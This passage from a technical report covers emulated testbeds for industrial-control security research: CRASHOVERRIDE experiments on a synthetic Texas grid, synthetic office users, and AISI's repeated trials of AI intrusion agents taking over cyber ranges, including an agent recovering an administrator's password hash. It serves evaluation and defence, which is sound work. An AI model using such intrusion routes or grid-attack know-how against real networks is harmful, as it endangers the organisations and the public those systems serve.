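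A protective relay or PLC also measures voltages and currents at its terminals, which a network cable can't supply. A SCEPTRE program called Siren sends the simulated values to a data acquisition device, which turns them into electrical signals for the PLC's inputs. When the PLC switches an output, Siren passes the change back to the provider. Werth presented an early version in a 2018 poster and explained that each type of hardware had previously needed its own custom module, which took a long time to write.

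The fictional power company in Sahakian and colleagues' demonstration has four virtual RTUs and one real Siemens PLC. The team included the PLC because the company was worried about a weakness in that device, whose default settings accept commands from anyone on the network. The attacker sent a command directly to the PLC to set the generator to 100 MW, which the operator's screen would not have allowed.

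Sahakian and colleagues note that the experimenter can return the grid from a blackout to normal operation with a few clicks. But phenix doesn't control the memory of a real PLC. If an attacker changed the PLC's program, someone would have to restore it separately before the next run. Each parallel copy of the experiment would also need its own PLC.

### CRASHOVERRIDE on a synthetic Texas

The SECURE project used SCEPTRE to study the last step of its attack, in which CRASHOVERRIDE opens breakers in a power grid. Attackers switched off substations by hand in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, and CRASHOVERRIDE automated this in 2016. One of its modules sends commands directly to grid equipment and can keep opening the same breakers even if operators try to close them.

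The grid was a synthetic 2,000-bus model of Texas, developed at Texas A&M University. A bus is a point where power lines, generators and customers' supplies meet. The model also includes a control network with 1,251 substations and 150 control centres. Pinar and colleagues emulated a small part of this network, with two control centres, 11 substations and 49 relays, and coupled it to a PowerWorld simulation of the grid. Elsewhere in their report, they put the number of emulated substations at nine.

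The researchers carried out 800 runs of 150 seconds each, or about 33 hours excluding resets. Each run began with 30 seconds of normal operation, followed by two minutes of CRASHOVERRIDE. Dakota varied which relays the malware attacked, whether it acted once or repeatedly, and the time between actions.

Attacks on more relays generally caused a larger loss of load, meaning that the grid left more of its customers' demand unmet. But attacks on the same number of relays had very different results. There are 211,876 ways to choose four relays out of 49, and some relays matter much more to the grid than others. The average loss was therefore a poor guide, and the team also fitted a line to the 95th percentile:

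$$L_{95} = 440.18 + 27.10\,n$$

Here $n$ is the number of RTUs the malware attacks. Quantile regression fits the line by penalising a run above it 19 times as heavily as a run the same distance below, so about 95% of runs should fall below the line.

The formula gives 549 for an attack on four RTUs and 1,768 for all 49. Pinar and colleagues call the quantity "normalized loss of load" but don't explain the normalisation or give a unit, so these numbers can be compared with each other but not converted into megawatts or customers without power. They also don't state the range over which the formula is valid. It can't apply to more than 49 RTUs, the number in the emulation, and it fails at zero, where it gives a loss of 440 without any attack. About 40 of the 800 runs lie above the formula's values, fewer than one for each possible number of RTUs.

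The team also switched off the relays' protection functions to make the effects of CRASHOVERRIDE easier to identify. On a real grid, protection might limit the damage, or it might spread the outage by disconnecting lines that became overloaded after the first breakers opened. The fitted line could therefore be too high or too low for a grid with working protection.

### Finding the worst attack

Choosing relays at random is a reasonable way to model an attacker who doesn't know the grid, but one who does can do more damage than random tests suggest. Suppose a town has two power lines, either of which can supply all of it, so that it blacks out only if both are lost. A grid with 200 lines has 19,900 possible pairs, so a test of 1,000 random pairs has about a 5% chance of including this one.

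SECURE's optimisation team searched for the worst attack directly. The attacker disables up to $k$ components to cause the largest loss of load, and the grid operator then adjusts the remaining generators to keep the loss as small as possible:

$$\max_{\text{attacks on } k \text{ components}} \ \ \min_{\text{operator's responses}} \ \text{load lost}$$

This approach covers physical attacks as well as hacking, because it doesn't specify how the attacker disables components. SECURE compared its optimised attacks with 1,000 random ones on a standard test grid with 118 buses, and the optimised attacks far outdid the random ones. An attacked bus lost its generators, lines and customers.

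The search becomes slow for large grids and for attacks on many components. It already uses a simplified model of electricity, in which the power on the line between buses $i$ and $j$ is proportional to the difference in their voltage angles, $f_{ij} = b_{ij}(\theta_i - \theta_j)$. This equation determines how power divides between parallel lines. In a faster version, the team left it out and let the operator send power along any route with enough capacity. The operator can then limit the damage at least as well as before, so the calculated loss for the worst attack is a lower bound on the loss in the original model. In some cases the faster version's results were as good as the original model's, or nearly as good.

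The team also calculated how best to divide a control network into segments. In this model, an attacker must take over a network at the balancing authority, which coordinates the grid, before moving to a control centre and then to the substations. Taking over each subnetwork uses one unit of the attack budget.

In a nine-bus test grid, an attacker who could take over five subnetworks was able to cut off the entire load of 315 MW. The designer then split the balancing authority's network, both control centre networks and five of the nine substation networks into two parts each. After the split, an attacker who could take over five subnetworks was able to cut off 215 MW, about two-thirds of the load. This is a reduction of 100 MW, although a label in the accompanying diagram gives it as 90 MW.

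Pinar and colleagues then tested segmentation on their part of the Texas network. They calculated the worst attack on the original network and on an optimally segmented one, and ran CRASHOVERRIDE 100 times against the RTUs that each attack would reach. The segmented network lost less load. However, the team only changed the malware's list of targets and didn't rebuild the emulated network with the new segments and firewall rules. The runs therefore checked the optimiser's choice of targets against a separate grid simulator, but couldn't show whether the new segments would have stopped an intruder.

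### A reactor's control network

Hahn, Sandoval and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Cyber Security Testing Platform for Industrial Control Systems*, used SCEPTRE to emulate the control network of a nuclear power plant. They simulated the plant's physical process with Asherah, a pressurised water reactor simulator from the University of São Paulo. They planned to replace Asherah's built-in controllers one at a time with virtual PLCs on the emulated network, where an attacker could interfere with them.

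The network had 62 virtual machines, of which 27 represented sensors and 26 represented actuators, the devices that operate pumps and valves. The others were four routers, two SCADA servers, a database for plant records, Asherah and a Siemens PLC. They all ran on one physical machine and used 57 GB of its 512 GB of memory. The team needed only three disk images because one small Linux image could serve as any sensor or actuator.

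By the time of the paper, the team had replaced one of Asherah's built-in controllers, the one for the reactor coolant pump, with a PLC running in Siemens's own emulator. They tuned it with the same engineering software they would have used for a physical PLC. The built-in controllers still ran the rest of the plant. Hahn and colleagues wanted to study how the timing and order of attacks on several controllers affect a reactor, but this requires more than one PLC on the network. In the paper, they demonstrated the pump controller and left the attacks for later.

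Even one commercial PLC caused problems. Siemens's licensing software tried to contact an internet server that the experiment couldn't reach, and offline licences that appeared to be unlimited sometimes expired. When this happened, the team had to take the virtual machine out of the experiment to renew the licence. The PLC's Modbus server also accepted only one connection per port, so the team added servers on ports 503, 504 and upwards. Some Modbus equipment may not work with these ports, and an attacker's port scan would find more open ports than on a plant that uses only the standard one.

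Hahn and colleagues claim that their virtual PLC was indistinguishable from a physical one to both the physics simulation and the network. They give no timing measurements to support this, and in tests by Fasano and colleagues, response times did reveal which controller was virtual. Those tests used OpenPLC, which Hahn and colleagues consider unrepresentative of real plant hardware, so the close agreement in control timing may not extend to industrial PLCs.

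### What the stand-ins leave out

Sahakian and colleagues write that SCEPTRE's virtual field devices have all the functionality of real ones, without the differences between vendors and firmware versions. Hart and colleagues had described them in 2016 as "low fidelity" devices with "high fidelity" protocols, a more useful description for someone planning an experiment. A virtual RTU can process a DNP3 command as a real one does and open the right breaker, but it doesn't contain the vendor's code, where many vulnerabilities are found. The table compares virtual field devices with the alternatives.

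| Field device | What it runs | Attacks it can reproduce | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCEPTRE's virtual device | Sandia's protocol code | Valid commands from the wrong sender | No vendor-specific flaws |
| Vendor's PLC emulator | The vendor's control software | Also changes to the PLC's program | Few vendors offer one |
| Physical device | The vendor's firmware on its own hardware | Also attacks on the firmware | Cost, and one device for each copy of the experiment |

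CRASHOVERRIDE can be tested on the virtual devices because it sends valid commands. The attack on the Siemens PLC required the real device, partly because it used Siemens's own S7 protocol, which Sahakian and colleagues do not list among those the virtual devices support. They consider running a vendor's firmware in an emulator a promising compromise between virtual and real devices.

Errors in the physical model are harder to notice, because the network can work perfectly while the plant behaves wrongly. Sandia's heater example starts at 25 degrees with a setting of 100, but its starting value for the difference has the wrong sign, so the simulated room cools by one degree on the first step before it starts to warm. The error is harmless in a deliberately simple example, but no check of the network traffic would find it. Hart and colleagues recommend industry-standard simulators where possible,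 partly because these are easier to validate.

A good simulator also needs the right data. Sandia National Laboratories' 2016 fact sheet *SCEPTRE* describes a hypothetical attack on a model of the western North American grid with 19,500 buses and a load of 170,000 MW, representing heavy summer demand in 2014. The same attack could have a different effect on a spring night, when other generators are running and the lines have more spare capacity. Sandia still wanted electric utilities to check whether the scenario was realistic.

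Sahakian and colleagues describe SCEPTRE as a mature modelling tool but do not compare its physical results with those of a real plant. They call for validation, sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification, and write that "much remains" to be done. SECURE's comparison with real relays covered only a port scan, so it doesn't test the physical results.

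## Synthetic users and background traffic

SECURE's attack on the power grid starts when someone in an office opens a link in an email. An emulated office has no people, so experimenters need synthetic users, programs that imitate a person's activity on an emulated computer, to open the link. Experimenters also need background traffic, the ordinary network activity unrelated to an attack. Synthetic users produce it as a by-product, but experimenters can also generate it without them by sending packets that resemble office traffic.

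### What an empty office gets wrong

The six desktops in the minimega example boot and then do almost nothing. If an intruder scans the servers, the scan is nearly all the traffic on the network, so a rule that flags every connection would catch it with few or no false alarms. That rule would be useless in a working office. Suppose 500 employees each open 200 connections a day, and a better detector wrongly flags one connection in 10,000, or ten a day. If it also flags five of the intruder's connections, the security team has to investigate fifteen alarms, two-thirds of them false. Braje (2016), in *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges*, adds that attackers often hide their activity in background traffic.

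Intruders also depend on other people's work. When an administrator logs in to a Windows desktop to fix something, the desktop may keep the administrator's credentials in memory, where an intruder who controls the machine can steal them. If this happens at random on each desktop, once every ten working days on average, an intruder who waits on one desktop for five working days has a 39% chance of getting the credentials. If nobody is using the network, the chance is zero, and nobody saves new documents on the file server or opens a malicious attachment.

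Most of these errors favour the defender, but the absence of employees also helps an intruder in some ways, because nobody is there to notice a strange window, report a suspicious email or switch off the computer at the end of the day.

### Replaying recorded traffic

The most direct way to fill an emulated network with traffic is to replay traffic recorded on a real one. A recorder saves every packet and its arrival time. Replay software then changes the addresses to match the emulated network and sends the packets with the same gaps between them. This preserves details that nobody thought to model. In *Replay of Malicious Traffic in Network Testbeds*, Hussain, Pradkin and Heidemann compared recorded internet attacks with artificial ones that sent data at a constant rate, and found that the recordings contained fine timing detail that the artificial attacks may lack.

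Recorded traffic can't adapt to a live server's replies, however. Each side of a TCP connection, the kind that most applications use, numbers its data from a random starting point, and the other side has to refer to those numbers in its replies. A live server picks a new starting point, so the recorded replies refer to the wrong numbers and the server rejects them. Replay software therefore usually sends both sides of the recorded exchange past a sensor. The sensor receives realistic packets, but no computer in the experiment takes part in the exchange, so the replay continues even if a firewall blocks the connection halfway through.

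Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a related problem with the recorded data it produced for DARPA's 1998 and 1999 tests of intrusion detectors. More than 160 sites downloaded the data, but Rossey, Cunningham and colleagues explain in *LARIAT* that recordings are difficult to use with products that query the computers on a network or respond to an attack by changing the network's settings.

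An intruder could read an unencrypted password in replayed traffic, but the password would work only if the experimenter had also created the account. Recordings from a real office may also contain private information, so some tools keep only part of the recording. According to the University of North Carolina, its generator Tmix needs only the packet headers from a real network to produce statistically similar traffic.

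### Generating traffic from a model

Lincoln Laboratory replaced the recordings with LARIAT, which generates traffic while the experiment runs. Its developers recorded the traffic at a US military base and worked out how many sessions of each kind, such as web browsing or file transfer, to expect in every 15-minute interval of the day. The software starts new sessions at those rates. It generates the contents of each session from models of managers, programmers, secretaries and system administrators, which include the probability that a programmer types each command. It also varies the delay between typed characters.

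The experimenter can double the traffic or remove one service, which a recording doesn't allow. The method also needs little hardware. Each traffic generator in the 2002 system could handle about 500 sessions at once, and three could fill a 100 Mbps network. Lincoln's own test network had about 60 active machines inside the firewall and 2,600 addresses outside it, most of which existed only in the generators' software. An intruder could not break into these simulated machines, steal files from them or use them to attack other machines.

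Generated traffic contains only what the developers put in the model. LARIAT initially produced very little Windows traffic, and makers of commercial detectors raised concerns about this. A detector tuned on that traffic might have raised an alarm at every ordinary login to a Windows office network, because its tuning data had included none. Boothe-Rabek set out to add Windows traffic in *WinNTGen*, an MIT thesis.

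### protonuke and the Searchlight mixes

minimega comes with a traffic generator called protonuke, a single program that acts as either client or server. Sandia National Laboratories' *Module 42*, the tutorial for it, describes how it works. A web client picks a host at random from a list, requests a page and downloads the images and scripts that belong to it. It then adds the links on that page to the list and picks again. The gaps between requests follow a normal distribution, with an average and spread that the experimenter can set. Other clients send emails, post chat messages, or keep a remote login session open and occasionally send a few characters, as a person typing would.

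Sandia's 2016 slides list about 30,000 built-in emails in four languages and state that a single protonuke thread can fill a 40 Gbps link. However, the traffic is not very convincing on close inspection. protonuke chooses a new random username for each email unless the experimenter sets one, so an observer would see thousands of people who each write only once. The chat clients build their messages from lorem ipsum filler text. The mail server accepts messages but has no mailboxes for an intruder to search, and the wording of its replies identifies it as protonuke. An experimenter can fix some of this by supplying better emails and pointing the clients at a real mail server.

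The Searchlight team, which tested network analysis tools on minimega, started with protonuke and soon needed more. In the slides for their paper, Kocoloski and colleagues list "lack of traffic realism" among their challenges. Their virtual machines had no internet access, which some parts of protonuke required, so the team gave it web pages to serve. They also added two kinds of traffic:

- **Remote typing.** The team recorded someone editing text and replayed the keystrokes at 60, 200 or 400 characters a minute, with or without bursts.
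- **Video.** A real Chrome browser played an animated film from a web server, in one of three resolutions and over one of three streaming protocols.

They combined these with transfers of 200 MB and 1 GB files to make the 26 mixes for testing Fresnel, a prototype that identifies types of traffic. The mixes are suitable for testing whether Fresnel can tell video from typing, but they would be weaker evidence that it recognises typing by people in general, because the typing came from a recorded sample session. A good score could partly reflect similarities between copies of the same recording.

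### Traffic made for one question

SECURE's researchers generated background traffic to suit the question they were studying. The malware traffic study, which counted Snort's alerts, needed ordinary packets that arrived at a plausible rate and occasionally matched a rule by accident. The packets didn't need to belong to a sensible email. Pinar and colleagues argue that this approach can be more effective and efficient than using a general-purpose generator, though they also see value in one that researchers could adapt.

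Traffic tailored to one question may be useless for the next. The same packets could not test a detector that raises an alarm when two computers communicate for the first time, because that detector depends on which computers normally communicate with each other.

The SECURE team worked with Georgia Institute of Technology on a more general method that treats a network as a graph, with a point for each machine and a line between any two that communicate. They generated graphs with a chosen $k$-core structure. A $k$-core is the largest group in which every member has lines to at least $k$ other members. If 50 desktops each use the same three servers and never contact each other, the whole office is a 3-core, and it has no 4-core. If a generator connected the machines at random instead, the pattern would be very different, and a scan from one desktop to all the others would stand out much less.

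The team also modelled how often each pair connects. A desktop might check the mail server 200 times a day and open the payroll system once a month, so a payroll connection at night is more suspicious than another email check. Pinar and colleagues left network traffic for future work, so these generators produced graphs rather than packets.

### Driving real applications

A synthetic user can also generate traffic by operating real programs in its own virtual machine. Braje describes how Lincoln Laboratory rebuilt LARIAT to work this way. Its virtual users write documents, email each other and browse the web with the applications an employee would use. Opening a web page therefore triggers the name lookups and other side effects that a traffic model might omit.

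LARIAT controls many applications through their programming interfaces. For applications without one, its K0ALA component uses the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. To open a website, it finds the image of the address bar on the screen, clicks it and types the address. If the office mail server fails, a virtual user can switch to webmail, whereas replayed traffic would keep going to the failed server.

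Because the users run real software on virtual machines, they can click a malicious link or download an infected file, and the malware can then run on the machine. The users also need websites to visit, since the networks are usually cut off from the internet. Lincoln copied pages from tens of thousands of websites and hosted them itself. It could not copy Gmail, so it used an open-source webmail program under Gmail's name.

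This realism takes more hardware. At 4 GB per desktop, 300 users need 1.2 TB of memory, while a 2002-style traffic generator could imitate the same number of sessions on one machine. Experimenters can combine the two methods. Braje reports using a commercial packet generator to add volume to the traffic from LARIAT's users.

GHOSTS, from Carnegie Mellon University, also drives applications. *D2U* (Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) reports that GHOSTS settings files list what each user does and supply sample text for emails and documents. The simulated users therefore behave as the person who wrote the files imagined. *D2U* also describes a project that replayed the recorded actions of West Point cadets to test insider-threat detectors. Another system it covers is DASH, whose simulated users have goals, misunderstand security and make worse decisions under stress.

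### Oak Ridge's model of a working day

Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed D2U, or Data Driven User Emulation, to base synthetic users on recorded behaviour without replaying the recording. Oesch and colleagues used 42 days of data, collected over about two months by a script that recorded the foreground application on one author's computer every half second. They reduced the data to one application per five seconds and grouped rarely used applications together.

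They first tried a Markov chain, in which the next application depends only on the current one. The generated user switched applications far too often. The reason is easiest to see with a worker whose visits to an application last 10 seconds nine times out of ten and 30 minutes otherwise. The average visit is about three minutes. In the chain, the user stays in the application at each five-second step with a fixed probability, which has to be about 0.9735 to give that average. The probability that a visit lasts for 30 minutes, or 360 steps, is then

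$$0.9735^{359} \approx 0.000065$$

The chain matches the average, but only about one in 15,000 of its visits is a long stretch of concentrated work, compared with one in ten for the real worker.

Oesch and colleagues solved this by choosing the next application and the length of the visit separately, with the lengths taken from the recordings. To stop the generated user from working at odd hours and logging out at midday, they also sorted the recorded hours into seven types by how much time the researcher spent in each application. The model picks a type for each hour of the day, based partly on the previous two hours, and generates activity typical of that type.

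The resulting sequence goes to software on a virtual machine that browses the web, edits documents, sends emails and runs commands. By 2021 Oak Ridge had more than 300 of these synthetic users running in a testbed. Like minimega's agent, they get their instructions through a channel outside the emulated network. The data included little about what people do inside an application, so the users choose websites, for example, from a list of the 100 most popular in the United States. Few offices would have browsing patterns like this.

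For the testbed, the team also used a model of a second author, so the 300 synthetic employees were based on only two researchers. A detector that looks for people who behave unlike their colleagues might perform better in such a uniform office than in a company with accountants, managers and IT staff. Oesch and colleagues planned to record other kinds of worker.

### Data and tests behind the four tools

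Of these tools, protonuke and D2U come from national laboratories. Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where GHOSTS originated, are federally funded research centres that work mainly for the Department of Defense. The table compares their tools.

| Tool | Developer | Built from | Test of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| protonuke | Sandia | Stored emails and randomly generated web pages | None in Sandia's tutorial |
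| D2U | Oak Ridge | Recorded application use, mainly from one researcher | Generated days compared by eye with recorded ones |
| LARIAT | Lincoln Laboratory | Traffic from a US military base and models of several jobs | None in the 2002 and 2016 papers |
| GHOSTS | Carnegie Mellon | Settings files written by people | None described by Oesch and colleagues |

Oesch and colleagues call their evaluation qualitative. They compared charts of generated days with charts of the days they had used to train the model, so a model that had memorised the training days would also have passed.

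### Users that can read and reply

None of these statistical models responds to the content of an email. D2U can open a mail program at a realistic time of day, but a message from an intruder posing as the IT department doesn't change what it does next. Oesch and colleagues proposed in 2021 that emulated users should eventually read messages and answer them sensibly, and Braje wanted virtual users that could react to pop-up windows. A language model could provide these abilities.

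The cost depends on how much of the work the language model does. If it chooses one action a minute for eight hours, and each choice requires about 3,100 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), each user requires roughly 1.5 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is about $1.50 a day per user, or $450 for 300 users. If a model like D2U chooses the actions and the language model only writes 20 emails of 1,000 tokens each, the daily cost falls to two cents per user, or $6 for all 300.

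Splitting the work this way also makes experiments easier to repeat. The experimenter can generate the emails and documents once and reuse them in every run. Replies to an intruder have to be written live, so they will differ from run to run.

A synthetic user that writes fluently may still be a poor model of an employee. If 5% of a company's staff open malicious links in its phishing tests, the emulation needs users who do so 5% of the time. A random number generator set to 5% would match this better than a language model that decides email by email and ends up opening 0.5% or 40% of the links.

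### When synthetic activity is realistic enough

Tests of realism usually start by comparing measurements such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets. The statistics Sandia used to compare testbeds, such as the KS test, would work here too. Replayed traffic would pass any such test because it has the same packets and gaps as the original, but it gives an intruder no computer to enter and no login to steal. Two programs that exchanged meaningless encrypted data at the right times and in the right amounts would also pass. Passing is enough when the experiment measures only traffic, as in a test of how many packets a sensor can handle.

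Failing such a test isn't always serious either, because traffic can differ from the original in ways that no detector or intruder would use. *LegoTG*, a traffic generator planned by ISI, which ran the Searchlight tests, would let users define realism for themselves. Its developers expect the results to predict how well a defence will perform in practice, but they will do so only if the user chooses the right definition.

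A broader test is to ask a judge, either a person or a program, to tell generated days from real ones. This resembles Gabert's measure of how easily a program can recognise an emulation. The real days should be ones that the model was not trained on, and the test needs many days of data to give a clear answer. With 42 real and 42 generated days, a judge who guesses will usually score between 39% and 61%, so a score of 60% would not show that the judge can tell them apart.

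Experiments with detectors should check whether the synthetic network produces false alarms at the same rate as the real one. The experimenter runs the same detector on both and counts the alarms caused by ordinary activity. If the real network produces ten a day, ten days of running should give about 100 on each, and the totals have to differ by about 28 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The experimenter should also check which activities cause the alarms, because the totals can match even when the causes differ.

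When an intruder steals logins and moves between machines, the outcome of the attack matters more than the traffic. A laboratory could run a scripted attack while volunteers do their normal work in an emulated office for several days, then repeat it with synthetic users. It would compare how long the intruder took to find a usable login, how many machines the intruder reached and when the defenders noticed. This is the most direct test but also the most expensive, because detecting a difference between the two offices may take many repetitions of the attack.

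Experimenters can also check a result without volunteers by changing an uncertain assumption about the users and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Suppose an intruder emails a malicious link to everyone in an office, and each person opens it independently with a probability somewhere between 2% and 10%. The chance that at least one person opens it is between 70% and 99.8% in an office of 60, and between 11% and 47% in an office of six. An experimenter who emulates the larger office could work with a rough guess, but one who emulates the smaller office would first have to find out how often real employees open such links.

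## What a repeated trial of an AI intrusion agent requires

In most of the experiments so far, the intruder was a script, so the researchers knew its commands in advance. An AI intrusion agent consists of a language model, which chooses the commands, and a program called a scaffold, which runs them and returns the output. The model reads the output before deciding what to do next, so two attempts on the same network can take quite different routes.

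A trial is one complete attempt by an agent on a network that starts from a defined state, with its outcome recorded. Before the first trial, the experimenter has to set the starting state, the goal, the agent's tools, its time and token budget, the stopping rule, and the scoring method. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, has published enough about its trials to show why each choice matters.

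### The Last Ones

AISI first probed models through chat, then used capture-the-flag challenges, small puzzles in which the solver breaks into one system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and left out defensive monitoring. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, whole networks made for practising or testing attacks. It calls them simulated, but at least the newest one runs real copies of Windows, which makes it an emulation.

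The Last Ones is a range that represents a company with about 20 machines on four subnets. The agent starts with access to the network and must take it over completely. The designers planted a 32-step route that begins with finding out what is on the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it, an average of about 38 minutes a step.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first full successes, from April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, so skill at separate tasks did not guarantee that it could chain 32 steps together. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so 3 of 10 is the success rate for that limit and would probably rise with a higher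 one.

AISI also counts the steps completed, which distinguishes an agent that fails at step 2 from one that fails at step 30. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Since three attempts reached step 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18:

$$\frac{10 \times 22 - 3 \times 32}{7} \approx 17.7$$

If all the steps were equally hard, an agent that finishes 30% of the time would average only about 12 steps in its failed attempts. The actual failed attempts got further, which suggests that a few difficult steps stopped most of them, though ten attempts are too few to be sure. An average also doesn't show how many attempts it is based on. AISI gave some older models 15 attempts at up to 10 million tokens but only five at up to 100 million.

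A step count doesn't explain a failure. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked the skill for that step or had lost track of its plan. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network on Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

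### What ten attempts can establish

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, while the most capable models had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10.

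The table adds the exact 95% interval for each result, calculated from the published counts. If the true success rate were at the lower end of the interval, a result at least this good would occur 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, a result this poor or poorer would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Model | Range | Completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
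| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3, July | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap widely. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and succeeded nine times in twenty attempts between them, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower suggests it is, but the results on The Last Ones are weak evidence for it. Ten attempts per model are enough to detect larger differences. A split as uneven as Kimi K3's 1 success and the best model's 7 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

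To have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 30% from one of 60%, an experimenter needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55} + 0.84\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{(0.6-0.3)^2} \approx 42$$

trials on each side. The 0.45 is the average of the two rates. The simpler formula used for the Snort detection rates gives 39 or 40. With ten trials on each side, the chance of detecting the difference is only about a quarter.

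The tokens for 84 trials are affordable. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly \$85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and \$1.19 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 84 such runs would cost about \$7,140 with Claude or \$100 with DeepSeek. Time is a tighter constraint because emulated networks run in real time and newer agents work for many hours.

### Why trials differ

Some of the variation comes from the model, which usually picks each piece of a command at random from likely continuations, so one attempt may start with the web server and the next with the file server. The agent's early choices also determine what it reads later, so a small difference can grow over hundreds of commands.

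Removing the randomness from the model's choices would not make an agent's attempts identical, because the network also varies between runs. A scan may list machines in a different order, or a busy server may respond too late for a tool with a five-second timeout. Such differences often change only the timing of a scripted attack, but an agent may treat the slow server as switched off and never try it again.

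Experimenters can separate the variation caused by the model from the variation caused by the network. If they save the network's state halfway through an attempt and let the model continue from there several times, most of the differences between the endings will come from the model. If they replay the agent's recorded commands on fresh copies of the network, any differences must come from the network. But a replay can't adapt, so it fails when a password or file name changes between copies.

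The choice of network is a third source of variation, which repeated attempts on one network can't measure. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence in that comparison because it has far fewer of them.

### One network many times, or many networks once

Repeated trials on one network can support claims about that network, such as that a new model does better than an old one there or that an added firewall stops the agent. A claim about what an agent can do to company networks in general requires a sample of company networks.

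Suppose an experimenter runs $R$ trials on each of $K$ networks. For estimating the average success rate across all networks of that kind, these are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{KR}{1 + (R-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials on the same network. It is 0 if the choice of network makes no difference and 1 if all trials on a network end the same way. With $\rho = 0.5$, 40 trials on one network are worth about two independent trials, four trials on each of ten networks are worth 16, and one trial on each of 40 networks is worth all 40. The same reasoning favoured many settings over many replicates in SECURE's malware study. With a single network, the experimenter can't even estimate $\rho$.

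AISI applies this principle to its separate tasks. To estimate the uncertainty in its results, it draws a random sample of tasks, then a random sample of the runs on each, and repeats this 1,000 times. It left the ranges out of its trend estimates because it had only two ranges in May.

The results also apply only to networks like the ones in the sample. The Last Ones contains a deliberate route to the goal, but a real company's network may have none or several. Running The Last Ones another thousand times would not show how common such routes are in real networks.

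### Zero Energy

By December 2026, AISI had a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive research. Its designers did not plant a route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The agent starts on a Linux machine with hacking tools but no login. It has to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores, of the main administrator in the research part of the network. A program can check whether the agent recovered the hash without judging how it did so. But a network without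 a planned route has no list of steps to count, so any partial score has to use milestones, such as the first stolen login.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its other run short. The exact intervals are 74–100% for 12 of 12 and 72–100% for 11 of 11. Counting the lost run as a failure would reduce the lower bound for GPT-6 Astra to 62%. Experimenters should decide in advance how to treat lost runs, particularly because faults are more likely to interrupt long runs, which may be the ones where the agent is struggling.

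All these runs started with the same mistake in the router's settings, which let the agent forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. It could therefore reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside. Repeating the trial couldn't reveal a mistake present in every run, so the intervals describe an agent that starts partly inside the network. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

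Virtualization also changed the starting state. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. One of them was Credential Guard, which makes stored logins harder to steal. A company with those protections on might be harder to attack.

The result strongly suggests that the Astra models can solve this network reliably, but Zero Energy is only one network. If it were a random draw from all hardened company networks, one success would be compatible with the models being able to solve anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without help. He bases this on the security practices his organisation commonly sees. He also notes, in Infosecurity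 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on his knowledge of those networks, and more runs on Zero Energy would not strengthen it.

### Six requirements

Repeated trials need a clean reset, many copies at once, varied networks, automatic recording, active defenders and isolation.

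A reset has to restore everything that an earlier trial could have changed, including disks, accounts, passwords and the counts kept by security tools. Those counts caused the disagreement between Sandia and Texas A&M over Snort. The agent has to be reset too, because its notes from one trial could reveal the route in the next. An automatic check should then confirm the starting state. For Zero Energy, the check could have tried to reach the protected servers from the attacker's machine and reported an error if it succeeded.

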